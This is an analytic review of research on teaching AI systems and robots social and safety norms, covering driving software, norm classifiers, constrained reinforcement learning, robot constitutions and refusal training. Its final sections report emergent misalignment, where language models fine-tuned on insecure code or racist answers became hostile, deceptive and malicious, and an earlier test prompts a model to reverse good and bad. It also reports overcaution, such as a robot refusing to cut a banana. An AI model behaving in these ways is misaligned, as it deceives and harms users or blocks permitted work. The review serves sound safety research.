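The main public evidence on whether cars using FSD obey traffic laws comes from complaints and crash reports. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which the cars appeared to break traffic laws, mostly by running red lights or entering lanes of oncoming traffic. Fourteen involved a crash or fire, and 23 people were injured. By December the count had reached 80, according to EVMagz. The reports aren't enough to calculate a rate of violations, because people don't report every violation and NHTSA's notice doesn't state how many miles the cars drove.

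The incident reports also do not show that the cars learned to run red lights from people. In some incidents the car stopped fully at a red light and then drove into the intersection, and several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This suggests that the software misread the signals, since a copied habit would show up at many intersections. Better grading of human clips would do little to fix such an error. A habit like the rolling stop would hardly appear in these reports, because it seldom leads to a crash or a complaint. Measuring it would require counting how often the cars stop completely when nobody else is there.

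## Teaching social and moral norms

Recordings of ordinary drivers can't teach a car to stop fully at a stop sign when hardly any of those drivers do, so somebody has to add the norm. Researchers have tried using a comic strip that shows children how to behave, demonstrations that follow an unstated rule, praise and criticism, a limit on unsafe acts, and rules written in plain English. The experiments from before 2023 used games and small simulated worlds. Their models are now of historical interest, but the experiments still show what happens when following a norm reduces the learner's reward.

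### A classifier trained on a comic strip

*Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. It shows two characters in the same everyday situation, where Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so each panel comes labeled as an example of good or bad behavior.

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that a model couldn't rely on the name "Goofus". They then trained classifiers on half of the sentences to predict whether the behaviour was normative, meaning in line with what society expects. The best classifier, built on the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic only 82% of the time, so the classifier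 had probably learned some of the comic's own standards or style as well as general manners.

The researchers also tested the classifier on plot ideas from *Plotto*, an old handbook for fiction writers, and on summaries of science-fiction stories. Crowd workers labeled both. The second column of the table, calculated from the paper's precision and recall, shows the accuracy of giving every sentence the more common label.

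| Source of the sentences | Same label every time | Trained on the comic | Also trained on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic | 51% | 91% | – |
| *Plotto* | 74% | 74% | 84% |
| Science fiction | 63% | 65% | 87% |

The third column doesn't fully support the conclusion Frazier and colleagues draw from it, that the comic gives a model a strong starting point for other tasks. The classifier's labels correlated with people's, so they weren't random, but on *Plotto* it was no more accurate than giving every item the same label. A second model, XLNet, did better on science fiction (73%) and much worse on *Plotto* (54%). The larger gains came from labels for the new material.

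*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) later used the classifier trained on the comic to make a language model describe bad behaviour less often. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) added the comic's pictures and trained models to name the social principle that an action follows or breaks.

### The classifier beside a task reward

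In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues combined the comic-trained classifier with a task reward in three text games, where the learner picks each action from a list of commands. In Playground World, the learner loses no task reward by having good manners. In Superhero World, it has to stop a bank robbery, and the shortest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. In Clerk World, the learner stamps forms in a post office and loses the reward for one form each time it helps a customer or a colleague.

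The classifier reads a sentence describing an action and gives it two scores, g for good behaviour and b for bad. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways to use them:

reward = task reward × g
reward = task reward × (g − b)
new preference for an action = old preference × (g − b)

The last formula leaves the reward alone and changes the numbers from which the policy picks its next action.

In Superhero World, a learner given only the task reward came to favour the violent shortcut, while both methods that changed the reward almost always led to the peaceful route. In Clerk World, the same two methods produced almost no helping. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the reward for good conduct was too small to make up for the lost forms. Judging by the formulas, a simpler reason is that helping somebody earns no task reward, and multiplying zero by any score still gives zero. Changing the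 preferences did make the learner help, but its task score fell to about 40% of the best observed.

As printed, the preference formula also fails when a preference is negative, because it multiplies the preference by g − b. For an action with a preference of −2, a favourable g − b of 1.5 lowers the preference to −3 and makes the action less likely. If the classifier instead labels the action bad, with g − b at −1.5, the preference rises to +3. Adding the two numbers would avoid this.

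The classifier itself often misjudged the actions. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and these are some of the average scores:

| Action | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Helping teammates | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Making fun of others | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Shooting the robbers | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Persuading the robbers to surrender | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Going south | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Mocking people scored as better conduct than walking south. The wording of the descriptions also affected the results. In Superhero World, the second method preferred peaceful actions with two of the three sets of descriptions, but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third.

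A robot would have a further difficulty, because its movements don't come with written descriptions. A classifier that reads descriptions can judge only the conduct they mention. For example, "He brought her a cup of tea" could describe an arm that goes around the chair or one that crosses her lap.

### Pac-Man learns not to eat ghosts

A learner can also pick up a norm from demonstrations by someone who follows it. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) tested this in Pac-Man, where the player normally earns points for eating ghosts while they are vulnerable. The norm was not to eat the ghosts, and the learner had to infer it from 100 recorded games.

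They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much reward the recorded player attached to each of four events. The table shows the inferred weights, rescaled so that their total size is the same in both columns.

| Event | Points in the game | Weight inferred from the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +3 |
| Clearing the maze | +500 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −930 |
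| Losing to a ghost | −500 | −225 |

A policy trained on the inferred weights ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 on average, close to the limit of 1,370 for a player who eats none. A policy trained on the game's own points scored 1,676.

A third component then chose which of the two policies to follow at each step. It learned to maximise

λ × (inferred reward) + (1 − λ) × (game points)

where both parts include an estimate of what will follow later. At moderate values of λ, it used the norm-keeping policy whenever a ghost was vulnerable and the high-scoring policy the rest of the time. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, which was the main reason for keeping them separate.

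The number of ghosts eaten changed abruptly with λ. At 0.215 or below, Pac-Man ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. The table roughly explains why. Leaving aside later effects, eating a ghost is worth 200 × (1 − λ) − 930 × λ, which falls to 0 at λ = 0.18. The inferred norm is therefore a penalty that rewards can outweigh, like the penalty for reaching across somebody's lap at the start of this report, and a small change in λ can determine whether they do.

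The test was easy in two ways. The demonstrations came from a program that received an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and made random moves 3% of the time, so there was one clear norm and no disagreement about it. Eating a ghost was also already on the list of four events. An equivalent method for the drink robot would work only if somebody had thought to put "mug above a lap" on the list. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a philosophical paper, examines whether the ghost-avoiding policy deserves to be called ethical. One reason for doubt is that the inferred weights combine the norm with ordinary good play, such as clearing the maze and staying alive.

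### Instruction, praise and criticism

In early studies by Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle at Brown University, most participants who trained an agent to behave appropriately in a medical setting sometimes told it what to do and sometimes rated what it had done. People who teach children manners also rarely stick to one method.

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, a short report from the same university in March 2022, built an algorithm that accepts both. The learner moves around a grid of 50 coloured squares, with a goal to reach and rooms it must not enter. It keeps an estimate of the reward for each colour and plans its route from these estimates. If the teacher names the correct action, the learner adjusts its estimates so that its policy would be more likely to choose that action. If the teacher instead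 gives the latest action a score f, the learner reduces

−f log π(a | o)

so praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely.

The teachers were programs, and how they scored actions greatly affected what the learners did. Some teachers looked far ahead and scored each action relative to the learner's current behaviour. With these teachers, learners that also looked far ahead reached the goal but often entered forbidden rooms, while short-sighted learners stayed out of the rooms but hardly ever reached the goal. Other teachers compared each action with ideal behaviour and added a penalty for immediate violations. With these teachers, learners that looked far ahead reached the goal and followed the norm.

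Hsiung and colleagues explain that the learner treats each score as a judgment of its latest action alone. Suppose a robot used to cut through two forbidden rooms and now cuts through one. A teacher pleased with the improvement may praise it, and the robot will treat the praise as approval for entering the room it has just entered. Judging by improvement may work for a skill, but someone teaching a prohibition should judge every action by the same standard.

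Mixing the methods worked well. A larger share of instruction tended to reduce violations, and a larger share of scores tended to help the learner reach the goal. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% scores. These programs chose at random when to instruct and when to rate. Hsiung and colleagues expect people to do better because they would choose deliberately, but this experiment can't confirm it.

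### Reward under a limit

In all these methods except instruction, a large enough reward can outweigh the norm. Constrained reinforcement learning instead scores unsafe acts separately, as a cost, and sets a limit d on the expected total:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price μ:

E[total reward] − μ × (E[total cost] − d)

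Training alternates between two steps. The policy changes to increase this expression, and then the price changes according to the measured cost:

new μ = max(0, old μ + step size × (measured cost − d))

The price rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls when the robot is well within it.

The drink robot from earlier succeeds 60% of the time by going around the chair and 90% of the time by reaching across the person's lap. Suppose each reach across has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, or one reach in a hundred servings. If the robot reaches across with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6 + 0.3p and its expected cost is p. While μ is below 0.3, the gain from reaching across exceeds the penalty, so the robot keeps doing it and μ keeps rising. Above 0.3, the penalty exceeds the gain. The best policy within the limit has p = 0.01 and succeeds 60.3% of the time.

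With this method, the designer doesn't have to guess the 0.3, as they would with a fixed penalty. If they make the task reward ten times as large, training raises the penalty to 3 and the limit stays the same. The designer only has to decide how often the robot may do this.

SafeVLA, which researchers at Peking University published in 2025, applies this kind of training to a VLA. In simulated household tasks, it reduced the total cost of unsafe behaviour by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, without lowering task success. Later papers accept the aim but criticise the method. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a soft objective, with nothing to enforce the limit when the robot runs. It adds a separate layer that applies explicit constraints to the robot's actions and requires no retraining. *ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that a penalty on expected cost often leaves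 some violations or makes the robot too cautious. In the example above, the penalty can swing above and below 0.3 during training, and the robot's behaviour swings with it.

*ShieldVLA* instead estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. If it can, training maximises reward, but when the robot is close to losing that ability, training teaches only recovery. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by a further 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. A vision-language model assigns the safety scores using a written rubric, so nobody has to label each step. However, the policy might learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as policies did with the critics described earlier.

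An average also hides how harm is distributed. A robot that lightly bumps a person's chair in every serving, with a penalty of 1 each time, has the same average penalty as one that scalds somebody once in a hundred servings, with a penalty of 100. Very low limits are also hard to verify. A robot that never reaches across anyone's lap in 100 test servings could still do so in about 3% of servings.

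Another drawback of learning from penalties is that the robot has to make some of the mistakes being penalized. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses this by training a video model to predict the result of each action and the likelihood of a collision, so that the policy can practise on the predictions.

Robots can complete tasks unsafely, so their conduct is worth measuring separately from their success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, a set of automatic safety checks on simulated robots. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time at tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of their attempts. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

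Most of the costs in this research measure collisions and other physical harm. As *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, a low cost doesn't by itself show that a robot respects privacy or has permission for what it does. For example, a robot could open a guest's suitcase to look for a mug and still have a cost of 0, because it caused no physical harm.

### Rules in plain English

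Some norms, such as a rule about suitcases, are easy to write in words. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) put lists of such rules, which they call constitutions, into the prompt of a vision-language model. They generated many of the rules automatically from pictures of homes and offices. A model proposed a change that would make a scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules against the bad ones.

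The same process produced a benchmark, ASIMOV, which also draws on injury reports from American hospitals. A model mainly has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The benchmark contains nearly 3 million instructions but only 1,140 human labels, and the test compares the model's answers with those labels.

Rules often fail in unusual cases. Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, would forbid surgery. The researchers therefore had a model invent situations in which a rule fails and then amend the rule, repeating the process up to ten times. They compared 339 constitutions, or sets of rules, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. To measure the effect of the rules alone, they repeated the test with a prompt telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution.

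| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines on what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two results in the last row. In normal use, that constitution improved agreement by only 4 points, and part of the gain may come from how the question was worded. Without rules, the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a given rule. A two-line constitution did slightly better than 128 long rules. The long constitution was far more useful when the model was told to reverse its values, because a specific rule, such as not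 leaving a fenced area, needs little judgement about good and bad. A developer worried about tampering would therefore want specific rules, although few people will review 300,000 characters of them and processing them delays the robot's actions.

Rules still need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model refused to approve cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

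ASIMOV-2.0, a successor benchmark, tests whether models understand physical danger and a particular robot's limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that three leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92% of the time on average. The models were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, and the best of them scored 74%. They did worst at applying a rule to a picture. When given a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked to point to suitable objects, they broke the rule in 39% to 75% of cases.

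Training reduced these errors with surprisingly little data. Jindal and colleagues wrote out the reasoning for 200 pictures with rules, listing every object and whether the rule allowed it. They trained a robotics model to imitate this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. The trained model broke the rules less often than every major model in the comparison. The method combines demonstrations, reward and written rules, but the model outputs a point on a picture rather than a movement.

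In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark along with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. The benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's reasoning model can stop a humanoid robot when somebody comes near and resume work once the area is clear.

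The planning model divides a task into steps and passes each one to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which produces the movement. Written rules for the planner are therefore good at catching a bad instruction, such as serving peanuts to somebody with an allergy. But the instruction "Put the tea on the table beside her" breaks no rule, and the VLA may still carry the tea over her lap. To prevent that, the planner would have to monitor the arm closely and stop it in time, or the VLA's training would have to include the norm.

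### What people do and what they ought to do

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people mostly act on what they value. If 199 out of 200 drivers roll through a stop sign, the inferred reward will give stopping almost no value. Many of those drivers might agree, if asked, that they ought to stop, but their behaviour alone can't show whether they hold that norm.

In 2017, Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz raised this kind of objection to proposals that machines could learn human values by inverse reinforcement learning. They argued that ethical judgement depends on things a model of behaviour can't capture, including what happened earlier and what would have happened otherwise. For example, a robot that takes a mug out of somebody's hand makes the same movement whether or not the person has just offered it. They recommended a hybrid approach instead of relying on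 observed behaviour alone.

One reply is that labelled data contain judgements about behaviour as well as behaviour itself. *Goofus & Gallant* records what the magazine's editors think of how children act, with Goofus showing what they reject. Graded driving clips, flagged mistakes and demonstrations by somebody deliberately following a rule also contain judgements. A policy trained on such data can behave better than most people do.

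This answers the objection only if the labellers judged the right thing. Frazier and colleagues told crowd workers to consider whether a behaviour would be surprising in its context. Rolling through an empty intersection surprises nobody, so it would pass that test. If the researchers had asked whether the driver ought to do it, they might have got the opposite label for the same sentence. The wording of the question is therefore part of the training signal, and developers should publish it.

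Even with the right question, a label shows only that somebody approves of the action. Al Nahian and colleagues accept this and call their approach descriptive ethics for a particular group of people. Frazier and colleagues also had to make judgements that their labels could not supply. They left out comic strips from before 1995 because social conventions had changed, and removed openly racist or misogynistic plot ideas from *Plotto*.

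Another reply is that rules can fill the gaps that examples leave, as with the full stop. People can also read a written rule and object to it, which is difficult with a million graded clips. But somebody still has to decide what the rule should be. A language model generated the constitutions from ideas of harm it learned from human writing, so they may repeat common blind spots. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review and edit every constitution before use.

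Together, the two replies are convincing for norms that people can easily state but break when they are in a hurry, such as stopping at a stop sign, but less so for norms that people disagree about.

### Disagreement, place and role

Researchers have often dealt with disagreement among labelers by discarding the disputed examples. Each sentence from *Plotto* and the science-fiction summaries had five labels. Frazier and colleagues discarded *Plotto* sentences with more than one dissenting label, and science-fiction sentences with any. This reduced the *Plotto* set from 900 sentences to 555 and the science-fiction set from 800 to 445. Jindal and colleagues also dropped questions on which their raters disagreed.

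Discarding the sentences people disagreed about gives the test clear answers, but it leaves out the hardest cases, which a robot would still have to handle. After further training, the comic-trained classifier reached 87% accuracy on the remaining science fiction sentences. If it matched the majority on only half of the discarded sentences, its accuracy over all 800 would be about 71%.

Taking a majority vote keeps those situations but hides the disagreement. Suppose three out of five people think the drink robot should knock before entering a bedroom with an open door. The majority label is the same as if all five had thought so. Training on the share, 60%, would keep the information, and the robot could ask when the share is near 50%. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that robots could ask people to settle such disagreements, but leave this to future work. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*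 adds that the value of asking has to be weighed against the delay and the burden on the person.

Some disagreements disappear once the data include who gave each label. Suppose that 70 labellers think the robot should serve whoever asked first, and 30, from families with a different custom, think it should serve the oldest person first. A policy trained on the majority label will follow the wrong custom in the homes of the 30. A policy that receives the household's custom as an extra input, like the quality and speed labels described earlier, could be right in both kinds of home. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly proposed that learning from demonstrations should use the differences between people's versions of a norm instead of pooling them all.

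Even when everybody agrees on the norms, what is acceptable depends on where a robot is and what its job is. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a factory may want its robots to freeze when people are around, whereas a hospital may need them to work close to patients. They also note that picking up a chainsaw is fine for a construction robot that has to demolish a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Similarly, a care robot may have to reach across somebody's lap to straighten a blanket. If an earlier reach was labelled "bad" because the robot was carrying a hot drink, but the label doesn't mention the drink, training may teach the robot not to reach for the blanket either.

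## Behaviour outside the labelled cases

Any set of recordings fits several rules, so the rule a policy has learned becomes clear only when the situation changes. A robot that won't reach for the blanket, for example, has learned the wrong rule even though the label was correct.

### Cues that accompany the right action

*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on learning from camera images, gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands beside a bowl. The policy can locate the cup directly or from the position of the bowl. Both methods predict the recorded actions equally well, so the cloning objective can't favour the right one. If somebody later moves the bowl, the robot may reach for a spot where there is no cup.

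Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but is not the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A driver brakes for a pedestrian, and braking turns on a light on the dashboard. Because braking lasts for many video frames, a network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict the driver's action in most of those frames with the rule "brake when the light is on". When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may never start braking.

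Extra information can make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulator in which one policy received the car's recent path and another did not. The policy with the extra information predicted unseen recordings better, so a developer judging by prediction error would have chosen it, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 on average compared with 3.4, with a lot of variation).

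The remedy is to train one network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off. With two inputs, the mug and the bowl, there are four subsets. The robot then tries different subsets and compares the rewards, or an expert says what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. The bowl-following policy fails as soon as the bowl moves, so a few trials can rule it out. This method needs far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but someone first has to divide the observation into separate inputs, which camera images don't provide.

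Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found the same problem in networks that learn small corrections to a frozen policy. Suppose the frozen policy aims the gripper at a height of 11 centimetres and the operator moves it to 10. The correction to learn is −1. If the correction network receives the 11 as an input, it can learn to subtract the 11 and predict the operator's 10 from the images alone. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which a small network with little data will do badly. They removed that input, and with two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10% to 53%. They regard causal confusion in general as an unsolved problem, because each known case has needed its own fix.

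*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's comparisons also depended on the wrong features, even with many comparisons.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

For a VLA, the camera image itself can be the misleading cue. If every recording that shows a teapot comes with the instruction "serve the tea", the network can learn to serve tea whenever it sees a teapot. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain this with Bayes' rule. For an instruction ℓ,

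π(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o) × p(ℓ | a, o) / p(ℓ | o)

where p(a | o) is the policy that ignores the instruction. If the image always determines the instruction, both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and the instruction has no effect. Suppose instead that half of the recordings in the same kitchen show someone pouring the tea away. For the instruction "serve the tea", the fraction is 1 / 0.5 = 2 for a movement seen only in serving, and 0 for one seen only in pouring away. The network then has to use the words to fit the data.

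Lian and colleagues trained one VLA normally and another on images without instructions, then compared their success rates on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained on images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24 household tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO, varied positions | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO, varied objects | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 92.0% | 86.0% |
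| LIBERO, varied goals | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A score of 9.8% on the last test is about what a robot would get by picking at random among the ten tasks in the scene. In the other tests, a robot can tell the task from the scene alone, so a high score is almost no evidence of whether it follows instructions.

The table shows that a network can succeed without instructions, but it doesn't show that a network trained with instructions ignores them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving trained VLAs new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, did the new task 13.2% of the time and the task from training 60.9% of the time. Removing the object used in the training task doubled the average success of three VLAs on one group of tasks, from 20% to 40%, so the object's presence had caused some of the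 failures to follow the new instructions.

The camera's position can mislead a robot in the same way. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a real robot on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and another instruction filmed from a second viewpoint. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. They trace the problem to the way large datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras and tasks. For two laboratories with no instructions or viewpoints in common, the strength of the misleading link is

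4 / (C + 4)

on a scale from 0 to 1, where C adds up the variety of instructions and viewpoints within each laboratory, in bits. If each laboratory has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four sources of variety adds 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. Sharing some viewpoints between laboratories weakens it too.

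A robot that relies on the scene can also act without an instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six VLAs in simulation with an empty instruction. All six started moving in every attempt, and five often completed an unrequested task. Adding "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. One VLA trained to hold still no longer completed tasks without a valid instruction, but it still sometimes moved, and it also attempted impossible instructions.

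### Teaching with swapped instructions

Fang and colleagues applied guidance, the technique that exaggerates the effect of a "good" label, to the instruction. When a separate network made the prediction without instructions, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and it did the old task less often, down from 60.9% to 36.2% of the time. It still did the old task more often than the new one.

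Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, change the training instead. A recording of a robot putting a bottle on a rack is a good example for that instruction and a bad one for "put the bottle in the cabinet". By swapping instructions and actions between successful demonstrations, they create negative examples without recording any failures. One network learns to recognise mismatched pairs, and another learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, as in GAIL. Their outputs are combined into a reward:

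reward = (1 − w) log D_expert + w log D_match

D_expert is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and D_match is the estimated probability that it fits the instruction. The policy then trains on the original demonstrations with exponential advantage weights.

Some swapped pairs are not wrong. Grasping the bottle is the right start for both instructions, so labelling every swap as bad would penalise a correct movement. Kondoh and colleagues leave out swaps that are too similar to the original. When they replace both the instruction and the action, they treat the result as unlabelled, because the new pair may happen to match.

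These are the average success rates over four groups of simulated tasks, calculated from the paper's results:

| Change from the training conditions | Ordinary cloning (π0.5) | Offline reinforcement learning without swaps | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different task | 25% | 31% | 41% |
| Objects moved | 27% | 38% | 41% |
| Objects look different | 86% | 82% | 81% |

Swapping accounted for more than half of the gain on different tasks, but only a small part of the gain when objects moved. CounterAlign did slightly worse when only the objects' appearance changed. It outperformed the other methods on a real robot, but those tests changed the objects' positions and not the tasks, so they don't show that a real robot relied more on its instructions.

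Swapped instructions teach a robot whether a movement matches a request, but they can't teach it whether the request is acceptable. For example, pouring tea over somebody matches an instruction to do so.

### Obeying against habit

π0.7 can put dishes in the trash on request, although its recordings always show them going into a tub. Ai and colleagues found that it followed this reversed instruction much better than the company's earlier models. In another test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the data showed only the opposite. For this it needed help from a second model, which generated images of what each step should achieve.

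When a robot follows instructions, people have more control over it, but they may lose the accidental protection of its fixed habits. A robot that always puts dishes in the tub won't throw out somebody's plates if it mishears a word. A drink robot that always sets the mug on the table might do so even when told to hand hot tea to a toddler. Once a robot follows instructions reliably, developers have to teach it which ones to refuse.

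Training a robot only on safe demonstrations does not reliably prevent it from performing dangerous tasks. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement, one safe and one dangerous, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained vision-language-action models only on the safe tasks, then instructed them to do the dangerous ones. On a real arm, with props and a mannequin used so that nothing could get hurt, the model π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. The movements it had learned from the safe tasks also worked for the dangerous ones, and leaving dangerous examples out of the data had not taught it to avoid them.

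Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of examples in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the objects and returns to a safe position. This reduced the completion rate for dangerous tasks on the real arm to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same at 47.4%. In simulation, π0's completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4%. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions look alike, such as handing an object to a baby, where the danger depends on the object. Chen and colleagues conclude that in such cases the policy's actions depend on surface patterns rather than on whether the task is dangerous.

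A low completion rate is also weak evidence of refusal. Before the extra training, simulated π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61% of attempts. Many of the uncompleted attempts may have been fumbles rather than refusals.

### Stopping partway through

Most refusal training starts when the robot receives an instruction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task in simulation and then handed control to a policy trained not to do it. Some policies that never turned on a stove when they were in control from the start turned it on every time when they took over halfway. They had learned not to begin the task but had not learned to stop it once it was under way.

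The paper's own method, SAFI (State-Aware Fallback Imitation), takes recordings of the forbidden task and replaces every action with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. The policy trains on these together with normal recordings of the permitted tasks. The table shows the results after a takeover. An incident is an event such as a dropped object.

| Training | Forbidden task completed | Physical incidents |
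|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Increasing the error on forbidden recordings | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Returning to a starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% |

The method in the second row pushes the policy away from bad examples without giving it an alternative action. In every attempt, the robot then sent commands at the limit of what its controller accepts, and it dropped things more often than before. The method in the third row adapts the refusals from *HazardArena*. SAFI did best, but Liu and colleagues applied it only to tasks where holding still is a safe response. Holding still can be unsafe, for example when the robot is holding a full mug above somebody's lap.

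### Text tagged as good or bad

Language models are trained in a similar way, on examples and feedback, but with far more data. They are also easier to test in unrelated situations, because asking a new question takes almost no effort.

In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues scored short segments of a language model's training text and put a marker for good or bad before each one. The model learned to predict the text with the marker as an input, much as π0.7 later did with its quality grades. When given the good marker, it produced undesirable content, such as insults, up to ten times less often than a model trained without markers. This was also true for prompts chosen to provoke such content.

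*Safety Pretraining* (Pratyush Maini and colleagues, 2025) combined markers for harmful text with filtering, rewriting and examples of refusal. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. Because the methods were used together, the drop doesn't show how much the markers contributed.

Both experiments measured the kind of fault that the labels described, so they do not show what a model learns about other behaviour from its bad examples.

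### When bad examples spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code. The models then expressed hostility toward humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code, as Gulati and Raval (2026) recount in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. This effect, called emergent misalignment, nearly disappeared when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure, so the context must have changed what the models learned from it.

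The robots described above learned rules that were too narrow or tied to the wrong cue, whereas these models learned something much broader than their examples, closer to "be harmful" than to "write insecure code".

Gulati and Raval looked for the same effect in Gemma3-4B, a model that takes images and text. They trained it on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated everyday images. An AI judge scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 100, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7. On questions without images it reached only 41.2, so a developer who tested the model with text alone would have underestimated the damage.

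The paper also reports a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful, which suggests that a small share of harmful examples can cause much of the damage. But the figure needs checking, because the paper gives the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, in which all the examples were harmful and training adjusted fewer parameters. One of the two results may be a copying mistake.

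It is unclear how lasting such changes are. Gulati and Raval reduced the harm with further training on harmless examples but could not remove it. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) brought a misaligned model back to good behaviour from every stage of its bad training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also saw a very fast recovery at first, but then found that a surface feature of the data, a difference in the length of the training answers, explained most of it. When the lengths were equalised, the models could still be made misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

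### Robots built on language models

These results matter for robots because a VLA usually starts from a model that already understands images and text. π0.7 starts from a Gemma3 model with 4 billion parameters, the same size and family that Gulati and Raval tested. *RoboAlign* (2026) warns that training such a model on unsafe movements could bias any robot built on it, and that it is hard to find out afterwards what data a model was trained on. The paper did not test this.

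No published experiment appears to have trained a VLA on one kind of harmful movement and then checked for unrelated harm. Researchers could easily do this in simulation, for example by training a robot to knock over vases and then checking whether it starts handing people knives blade first.

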